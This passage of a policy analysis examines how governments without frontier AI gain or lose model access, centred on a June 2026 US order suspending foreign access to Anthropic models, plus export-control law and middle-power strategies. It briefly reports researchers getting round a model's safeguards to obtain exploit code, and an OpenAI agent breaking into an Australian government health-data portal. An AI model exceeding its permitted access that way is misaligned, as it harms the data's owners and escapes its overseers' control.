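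To test whether licensors lose leverage, researchers would need the terms of many contracts at more than one date, including contracts that ended, and the compute each licensee had at the time. Lerner and Merges had 200 contracts from an industry where small companies often disclosed their agreements to investors. AI has far fewer large contracts, and most of the companies involved have only recently begun to publish audited accounts or still do not.

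## How governments have gained and lost access to frontier models

In June 2026 the US government cut foreign users off from two frontier models, then restored their access 18 days later. AI companies had cut off customers before, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, but this time the supplier wanted to keep selling. The episode is the clearest evidence so far of the risk foreign governments face when they rely on an American company's models.

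### A model for selected partners

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It did not put the model on general sale because it was very good at finding software flaws and Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from using it. The named launch partners of the programme, Project Glasswing, were all American and included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

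On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO also gained access.

Anthropic chose the new partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A country could therefore gain some access through a power company or software supplier that many others relied on, while a government without such an organisation had little to offer by that criterion. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic had spent several weeks discussing the expansion with the US government.

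### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. He forbade it to give foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026).

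The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that its other models would stay available. Foreign partners that had only Mythos Preview therefore probably lost less than the headlines suggested.

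Lutnick did not explain in his letter what the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The administration's version, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), is that Amazon raised the concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

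Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a shutdown. In its tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the order kept little from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence. The finding that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's newest products came from a company that both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

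### An export licence for a conversation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's agency, controls exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. It can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one this broadly.

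Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He applied them to every foreigner, including citizens of America's closest allies.

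Using a hosted model is probably not an export, because a user in Seoul never receives the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the Commerce Department might defend its position by arguing that distillation makes access a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules treat ordinary software differently. Under the rules on releases to foreigners, a company that gives a foreigner in America a finished program without its source code has not made an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

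On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as it must by law before controlling an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and argued that a letter of this kind did not need one. By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

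Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter" in an article for the legal website Lawfare. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his main complaint is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it.

The weakness of the legal case for the order did little to help foreign customers. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day, and the lawsuit was only a week old when the order ended. A well-drafted supply contract would not have helped a foreign government either, because a supplier cannot normally be made to break its own country's law.

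### The price of reopening

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and to its own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then, Mythos 5 had already gone back to a set of American organisations. When the order ended, Anthropic was still talking to the US government about access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

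Anthropic promised to give government officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to help test them, and report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). It also promised to set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short of its commitments or circumstances changed.

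The settlement between Anthropic and the US government also made Fable 5 slightly worse for foreign customers, such as Japanese software companies. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

OpenAI accepted similar limits without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that the group had 20 members and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, including partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default.

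The arrangement was formally voluntary. It followed an executive order of 2 June that set up a framework for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release and to agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow that route. A foreign customer affected by such a request sees only a later launch date and has no refusal to challenge.

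### Bargaining with the supplier's government

A foreign licensee therefore has to bargain with both a company and that company's government. In the earlier example, a state with an alternative worth 40 and a supplier with one worth 10 split a gain of 50 equally, so the state kept 65 and the supplier received 35. If the supplier's government can veto the deal, would lose nothing by doing so, and bargains as an equal, each of the three gets a third of the gain. The state then ends up with about 57, the supplier about 27 and the government about 17.

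The government may take its share in forms other than money, such as early access to models or a promise that the buyer will keep Chinese companies out of its data centres. If these concessions would cost the company and its customer more than the deal is worth to them, there is no deal, even if both want one. In June the American government agreed terms with Anthropic, and foreign customers learnt the result.

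Foreign customers had some accidental protection. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it had to cut off American businesses too, which gave those businesses a reason to want the order withdrawn. A supplier that checked its users' nationality could have kept its American customers and cut off only the rest. Approving customers one at a time, as with GPT-5.6, has much the same effect. Better identity checks, which governments want for good security reasons, could therefore make it easier for Washington to cut off foreigners next time.

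### What Singapore asked for

Some European lawmakers responded to the June order by calling for the European Union to secure its own AI. Singapore has been more cautious. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament in a written reply on 6 October that the government asks frontier developers for information and access to their models where appropriate but does not require either. The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies* reports that she wrote that access to a model does not by itself give a complete picture of the risks, and that a rigid requirement might lead companies to share less. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports that the government preferred to build close relationships with the laboratories.

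That is a reasonable position for a small country whose market a developer could afford to lose, but it means the companies decide what Singapore gets. A week later K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon and asked them to tell governments about incidents in real time. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency* reports that the companies expressed "an attitude of cooperation" and that talks were continuing. The ministers had in mind a recent case in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June, and the Australian government took three months to find out.

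CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* reports that Teo had also argued that organisations without the most advanced models could still improve their defences with the AI tools already available. Those tools can help with many ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software, but are less effective against an attacker with a frontier model. Shanmugam favoured controls on who can use the most capable tools, though such controls could also shut out a state that supports them.

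### Ways of obtaining access or terms

States have tried several other ways to get access to advanced AI or some influence over it.

| Arrangement | What the state gives | What it receives | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements (UK) | Skilled evaluators and an outside check on the developer's safeguards | Early access for testing | The developer, at any time; the US government can also block access |
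| EU AI Act | Permission to sell in the EU | Documents, the right to test models and the power to restrict them | The EU, by changing the law; a developer can avoid it by staying out of the market |
| Data-centre deal (UAE) | Investment, energy and stricter security rules | Advanced chips and data centres | The US, by refusing further chip licences |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains and some distance from China's initiatives | Technology partnerships and investment | The US can stop treating a member as trusted |
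| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Diplomatic support for China's initiative | A voice in AI standards and closer ties with China | A member can leave; the benefits depend largely on China |
| TikTok joint venture (US) | Permission for the app to keep operating | A licensed recommendation algorithm to retrain | Depends on licence terms that are not public |

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. The British government signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Before Fable 5 was released, the institute worked with Anthropic, the US government and private testers to look for ways round its safeguards. Such testing lets the institute warn ministers about a model's capabilities before the public has it, but gives British hospitals and banks no right to use the model.

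The institute has leverage because its staff can do work that developers find useful. When Anthropic defended Fable's safeguards on 12 June, it cited testing by the institute and others. An outside evaluator's opinion helps a developer more than the developer's own, especially in an argument with a regulator. This leverage costs far less than a large computing cluster and can grow as models become more dangerous. But it did not exempt Britain from the order, which, as Anthropic described it, covered all foreign nationals and so would have included the institute's British staff.

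### The European Union's legal powers

The EU can legally require some of the access that Britain has to request. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, if necessary with access to source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules, including by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

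The EU's powers under the AI Act rest on the size of the European market. They last longer than a voluntary agreement because a developer cannot escape them without giving up its European customers. But they mostly let the EU keep a model out, and do not oblige a company to launch one in Europe or keep supplying it. Meta held back some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and in 2025 it refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. If the EU asks for more, more companies may release their best models there late or not at all.

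An American order like the one in June could also conflict with European law. A developer that let Commission officials test a model covered by the order would need a licence from the Commerce Department. If the department refused, the company would have to violate either the order or European law, and its executives could face prison for violating the order.

### Chips for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) used money and energy to get advanced hardware on its own territory. In May 2025 it agreed with the Trump administration to build an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, nearly five times the current capacity of the New Carlisle site. OpenAI and its partners are to use one gigawatt. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones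 to keep chips from leaking to China.

The US Commerce Department waited until November 2025 to authorise the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The UAE still needs American approval for each large expansion, so its promise to invest gives it less certainty of getting chips than the size of the campus suggests.

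BIS tightened its rules again in November 2026. Exports of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence unless the deal involves only pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS (2026) says the new rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule applies to hardware that has already left America. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it puts obligations on data-centre operators abroad as well as on exporters, mainly to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power.

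The UAE could tax the campus or delay its power supply, as in the obsolescing bargain, but Washington can refuse to license new chips when the existing ones become outdated. Hosting OpenAI's models also does not by itself give the UAE their weights.

The same November rule removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025, and the Trump administration had never enforced it. Foreign governments' access still depends at least as much on private letters from Commerce as on published rules, and governments cannot tell from those rules when Commerce will send a letter.

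### The American and Chinese blocs

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which promises members a voice in AI standards. Neither is a contract for access to models, but states that join hope for better treatment when they ask for chips, investment or technology.

Kazakhstan joined both the American group and the Chinese one in the summer of 2026. Its AI minister signed up to the American group in Washington in June and went to Shanghai three weeks later to make his country one of the Chinese group's 29 founding members, according to Business Standard. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity to offer. Earlier in the year it signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". Local officials say that Chinese investment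 in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, has joined the Chinese group and also wants to work with the Americans.

States in this position have leverage because both sides want them, much as Taiwan's laboratory could choose among rival sellers of a chip process. The US government is trying to reduce that leverage. The State Department has warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI. If the department enforces this condition, Kazakhstan may have to give up one of its two suppliers, and its terms with the other will probably get worse.

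Singapore is a member of Pax Silica, but the new chip rule still applies to it. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except in transactions with qualifying US-headquartered users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean one. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported Teo's response that legitimate businesses would keep trusted access to critical AI infrastructure. Singapore has said it is considering joining the Chinese organisation too.

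China's main offer differs from the American one because many of its best models are open-weight, so a government keeps its copy even if it later falls out with Beijing. Saudi Arabia uses technology from both countries. It has a deal with Nvidia for advanced American chips, and in September its AI company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. China also supports AI projects with public money. AidData, a research group at William & Mary in Virginia, has counted Chinese grants and loans for them in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. A loan can give the lender influence for longer than a model does, because the borrower has to repay it.

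### TikTok's algorithm

The United States has used access to its market to obtain a licence to a foreign algorithm. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. ByteDance stood to lose about 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it while the two governments negotiated.

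The Chinese government could block ByteDance from transferring the algorithm that chooses which videos TikTok users see to a buyer, because in 2020 China had added technology for personalised content recommendations to its list of restricted exports. In September 2025 a senior Chinese internet regulator, Wang Jingtao, said that China and the United States had agreed on a solution that included licensing the algorithm. A new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The joint venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

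Washington first demanded a sale but accepted a licence, and ByteDance kept a stake and much of TikTok's American advertising and shopping business. Both sides compromised because either could have stopped the deal. The 2024 law forbids the new company to cooperate with ByteDance on running the algorithm, so critics in Congress have asked how a licence can comply with the law. The public does not know whether ByteDance must supply improvements or in what circumstances it could end the licence.

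TikTok's algorithm is a recommendation system, not a frontier model. It predicts which video a user will watch next and depends heavily on users' viewing records. The joint venture has those records for American users and can keep retraining its copy. If a state licensed a frontier model, its copy would be outdated within months, and the state could not train a successor without far more compute. The threat to ByteDance, like China's car rules, also relied on a market that few other states can match.

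### A short record from one main supplier

Nearly all the evidence on losing access comes from a single case, the US government's June order against Anthropic. Anthropic was already in court challenging the Pentagon's February 2026 decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, and some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. If they were right, customers of other American developers face less risk of losing access than the order suggests, although the limits on GPT-5.6 show that OpenAI also faced pressure.

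The order also lasted only 18 days, so nobody knows how many foreign customers would have switched suppliers after six months, or whether allied governments would have obtained exemptions by then. No comparable case exists for a Chinese supplier, because foreign users of Chinese open models hold their own copies. If Chinese developers moved their best models to hosted access, their foreign customers would also depend on a government's export rules, which China already applies to algorithms.

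Much of what is known about the order comes from leaks, including the terms of Lutnick's private letters, which journalists obtained. Other companies may have received similar letters without saying so. Governments that were refused early access to a model have little reason to announce it, so access is probably harder to get than the known arrangements suggest.

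## The strategies analysts propose for states without frontier models

Since the June 2026 order, analysts have argued harder about what states without frontier models should do. Some would buy access on negotiated terms, and others would trade scarce inputs for it. Others would pool money to build a frontier model, or rely on cheaper models and concentrate on using them well. All must guess how quickly followers will catch up and how much power the leading suppliers will keep.

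### Carnegie's four scenarios

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and his Carnegie Endowment co-authors, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, sort the possible futures by how fast the frontier will advance and how large the "frontier premium" will be. They define the premium as "the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives."

| Scenario | Frontier progress | Frontier premium | What would help a middle power most |
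|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Getting cheap, good models into wide use before competitors do |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | The same, plus rapid changes to firms and public services |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A place among the customers with better access |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control of something the leading country needs |

Only the advice for Chokepoint World is Carnegie's own. The other rows are inferences from the scenarios' names and the two variables.

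Chokepoint World comes about if more compute keeps producing dramatic gains, the leading laboratories learn to block distillation and guard their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States would then have the means and a motive to restrict access to its best models. Carnegie advises some middle powers to find a position in the AI supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

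The two variables are linked, because progress that needs a lot of compute may also widen the leader's advantage. Since the world could also move from one scenario to another, Carnegie looks for strategies that work in several. It considers leverage over a chokepoint, an input that few others can supply, to be valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

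The bargaining formula shows why this could be right. Suppose access is worth 100 to a state and its supplier together, the supplier's outside option is 10, and they split the gain from a deal equally. If cheap models would give the state 85 without a deal, it pays 12.5 and would lose 2.5 from a cut-off. If they would give it only 20, it pays 45 and would lose 35. Now suppose the state could withhold an input and cost the supplier 30. That threat lowers the fee by 15 in both cases, but its protection against a cut-off is worth 14 times as much in the second case, where the premium is larger.

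This assumes that the threat hurts whoever decides on the cut-off. In June the US government made that decision, but Anthropic bore the commercial loss. A country may also be in two scenarios at once, since a lag of a few months matters little for translating documents but possibly a great deal for cyber defence.

### Negotiated dependence

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes a blog on AI policy, makes one of the fullest cases for buying access in *Import Imperatives*, an essay online by April 2026. He recommends "a mix of sovereign sub-frontier capabilities and layered, diverse import deals." He thinks AI will make competition so close that a country with slightly weaker tools could lose whole industries. His example is high-frequency trading, where firms build expensive infrastructure to gain microseconds. He adds that governments would need strong models to handle a flood of AI-written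 legal challenges and regulatory filings, and to defend themselves against attackers who have such models.

He thinks it is a mistake for middle powers to respond by building their own models. The leaders are adding computing capacity faster than their would-be rivals have even announced plans to. Government protection of a national champion that trails the frontier can do harm, because firms have to use weaker tools and officials delay changing course in the hope that the project will succeed.

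Ordinary subscriptions are not enough either, because developers often change their prices and the models they offer. Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with developers that cover the state's own use and set guarantees for contracts with the country's firms. He distinguishes three risks and proposes a separate defence for each.

| Risk | His comparison | Defence |
|---|---|---|
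| Higher prices or worse service | A difficult software vendor | Software that works with several models, and data centres not tied to one developer |
| Less supply when computing power is scarce | The oil cartel OPEC | Hosts in several countries, and some domestic capacity |
| A complete cut-off | Russia as a gas supplier | Secure domestic systems for national security, and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback |

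Leicht concedes that a state cannot fully avoid the risk of being cut off. Buying from several developers protects it much less against this risk than against high prices. If each of three suppliers had an independent 10% chance of cutting off a customer, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1%. But if all three are American and one government can order the cut-off, that chance could be close to 10%.

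In Australia, the main proponent of this approach is the United States Studies Centre, a research institute. Its *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues that the costs are prohibitive and that "Australia can't brute force its way to frontier AI capability." It argues that the immediate priority should be to influence how the United States shares its models with allies. The centre has also called its strategy *Sovereignty through managed dependence*.

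The best reply is *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, published in The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). It argues that in the most critical areas "reliance on negotiated access is a risk, not a strategy." This objection is compatible with importing models for ordinary business. Negotiation has also had some success. *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, also in The Strategist, reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency negotiated access to the restricted Mythos model to look for weaknesses in cyber defences.

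Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a form of negotiated dependence in which a state aligns with the United States or China in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and security. Its model is the UAE's data-centre deal. But alignment is "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. Even the UAE, a strong partner, needs American licences for most large chip purchases. Chatham House advises aligned states to put the conditions for suspending access in a bilateral agreement and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and leave if necessary.

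The other version is hedging, in which a state combines several foreign suppliers with domestic systems where independence is essential. Japan uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud companies while developing Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House recommends procurement rules that require systems to work with several suppliers, along with reserved funds and alternative contracts negotiated in advance. Hedging is harder to manage than a single partnership, and it can make all the suppliers' governments suspicious. The American warning to Pax Silica members about joining rival initiatives has probably increased that risk.

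Negotiated dependence relies on a state being able to replace any supplier, which requires several developers to stay near the frontier or followers to stay only months behind. It also relies on the supplier's government usually letting the deal stand, which a contract with a company cannot guarantee.

### Scarce inputs in exchange for access

A state that wants firmer guarantees can offer something harder to replace than its business as a customer. Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April, explains why that business may count for little. A software company can serve another country at low extra cost, but every additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce computing power. Security worries and domestic demand would also push the United States to restrict its best models.

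He proposes that allies give American cloud companies cheap energy and favourable terms for building data centres, in return for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. If the companies broke the agreement, the host could cut the power and leave them "on the hook for their capital expenditure on the now-unpowered datacenter." If Washington ordered them to cut off access, the companies would have a reason to lobby against the order.

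Chatham House suggests that states specialise in one or two parts of the supply chain and exchange those capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Its examples are ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. The paper also warns that a state can lose such an asset through a sale, and recommends that governments have the power to block such purchases. It says Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind now looks like a major strategic loss, though at the time it seemed a vote of confidence in British AI.

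Forethought has published a broader version of the idea, in which middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and ensure they get continued access in return. It acknowledges that guaranteeing this access is hard, since a country like Britain could do little if Washington later refused.

By October, Leicht had added industry to the exchange. According to Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, his essay *Alliance Engine* proposes that American laboratories supply the models while Europe supplies industrial data, expertise and factories. She quotes his central claim that allies with factories to offer can gain part of the growth from AI and some leverage over American AI companies. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax rules on industrial data. Each side would depend on the other, so neither could seize the other's share.

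All these exchanges assume that the supplier cannot replace the state's contribution faster than the state can replace the model. They can work even if followers are slow to catch up, but only if the supplier's power grows no faster than its dependence on that contribution.

### Caffarra's objection

Cristina Caffarra, an economist with experience of competition litigation, thinks these deals would weaken Europe. Her October essay calls the plan "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory." *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) restated the argument in November. It argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on outside options, and that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. It adds that a factory loses its outside option once it runs on one company's model and computing power.

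She also points to Europe's experience with search engines and app stores. European businesses built products on these platforms expecting fair terms, because an app store needs apps. But there were two app stores and about two million apps, so the stores had far more power than any developer. With industrial AI, the model would also take in a company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and prices, and she sees no reason to trust that this information would stay in Europe.

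Her argument fits the bargaining formula. Suppose a deal between a manufacturer and an AI company is worth 100, the manufacturer's outside option is 40 and the AI company's is 10. If they have equal bargaining strength, the manufacturer pays 35. If integration makes switching so hard that the manufacturer's outside option falls to 10, it pays 50 in the next deal.

Leicht would answer that the AI company has also committed itself. If leaving would cost it 30 as well, its outside option falls to −20 and the fee stays at 35. But if it could move its chips to another customer and lose only 5, the fee would be 47.5. The dispute is therefore about whether the two sides become equally dependent.

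For now the evidence favours Caffarra on data centres. While the compute shortage lasts, a supplier could replace a lost customer and move its chips, though not the building. A host that cut the power might also switch off the AI that its own firms use. In the model by Xu and colleagues, experience with one AI model makes a customer less likely to leave, which also supports her view on switching.

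Her conclusion that contracts cannot last is too strong. Philips and TSMC amended parts of their agreement and continued after its first ten years, and OpenAI got freer terms from Microsoft once other cloud companies wanted its business. Her case is also in tension with her claim that open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap with the frontier, since a factory should then be able to switch to another model. The factory is trapped only if its data formats, staff skills and infrastructure are expensive to change, however good the alternatives are. Leicht's earlier advice to build software that works with several models would reduce those costs if firms follow it before they integrate.

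The objection is also stronger against trading industrial data than against trading chip equipment. A company needs a factory less once it has learnt from the factory's data, while a chip maker has to go back to ASML for the next generation of machines.

### A shared frontier model

If neither contracts nor trades are safe enough, the remaining option is to build frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle powers do this together. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is one of its 29 co-authors. The paper describes a choice between "dependency" on American or Chinese systems and "weakness" from using less AI, and calls a joint project "the only viable path to achieving frontier competitiveness while preserving sovereignty at manageable cost."

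The economic argument for a multinational partnership is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share one training run while each pays for its own use. The leading training run is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. The partnership would save money by concentrating on promising areas instead of matching the leaders' spending. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so a well-funded project might attract many of them.

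Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost far higher, at about $500 billion over four years. His itemised estimates total $486 billion to $511 billion. Writing just after the June order, he reasoned that if frontier AI is decisive and the American government is unreliable, a state needs its own frontier system, and he called anything else "sovereignty theatre."

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
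| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Existing AI companies, such as parts of Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Rented and repurposed computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents for coding | 3 |

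Leicht says his chip and data-centre figures could be off by a lot, though he thinks they are the right order of magnitude. The total is about $125 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to invest in 2026. The project would need less than those companies because it would have few customers at first. It would still need a lot of computing power for experiments, which are not included in the often-quoted costs of single training runs.

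The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join. Governments would pay most of the cost and own the resulting company. Members would commit money they could not take back if they left, because Washington would probably try to lure some away with better bilateral deals. Experienced staff from American laboratories would bring methods with them, but Leicht expects this to become less effective as the laboratories keep their teams more separate. He thinks the project might produce a frontier model within about two years of launch.

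The project would depend on American chips throughout. To protect it, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield," under which the coalition would withhold chip-making machines and materials if the United States blocked chip sales. Nvidia would then have a strong interest in lobbying Washington to let the sales continue. However, the shield would use up the coalition's main leverage on a single project.

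Leicht himself objects that treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear customers, while facing American pressure and public hostility at home. "In the real world, none of this will happen," he wrote. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded on 19 June, he estimated that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

The blueprint and the *Moonshot* differ on how to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think new approaches could make up for less spending, citing DeepSeek and Mistral. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* likewise suggests looking for alternative kinds of AI. Leicht thinks this strategy is unlikely to succeed, because laboratories with more compute are also more likely to find a new approach. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most frontier performance supports his view, though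 it cannot rule out a breakthrough.

A joint project makes sense if the frontier premium stays large, licensors can exploit it, and methods spread quickly enough for newcomers to reach the frontier. But if methods spread quickly, the project is less necessary, because open models would improve quickly too.

### Open models and industrial use

A state that expects the premium to stay small can spend its money on using AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* argues that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, suggests that a group of such states could also bargain better if it could credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models.

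Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has the most developed plan. It aims for enough "capacity, choice, portability, and bargaining power" to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched. China is already strong there, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so they would avoid competing on price and focus on hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers may reject a Chinese supplier regardless of price.

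Japan's Noetra project would be a starting point for the plan. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robotics and other physical uses. Companies could train a shared model on their factory data while keeping the raw data in the plant, which would avoid some of the exposure that worries Caffarra. The plan would use cheap open-weight models where they can be adapted securely, and keep them as a fallback in case suppliers restrict access to better ones.

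Governments would create a market for these products by committing part of their purchasing to them and opening their tenders to one another's companies. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on procurement. If they committed 1% of that, they would spend about €20 billion a year, twice the maximum public funding for the EU's planned large AI computing sites. Trade rules limit preferences for domestic suppliers, but Brookings thinks security exceptions could cover some of these purchases.

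Brookings expects the plan to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American export rules would still apply to it.

Leicht, like Abecassis and colleagues, doubts that open models will remain good enough. In *Import Imperatives*, he warned that Chinese developers might stop releasing their best models once other countries depend on them. In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to block open releases when the models become dangerous enough. American companies also have commercial reasons to resist open releases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubts that Washington would welcome open models that undercut its companies' products four months after release.

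This strategy therefore assumes that followers stay within months of the frontier and keep releasing their weights. It also assumes that reliability and access to operational data matter more than having the best model. This second assumption seems plausible for railway control systems, where regulators take a long time to approve changes, but much less so for cyber defence.

### How Leicht's advice changed in 2026

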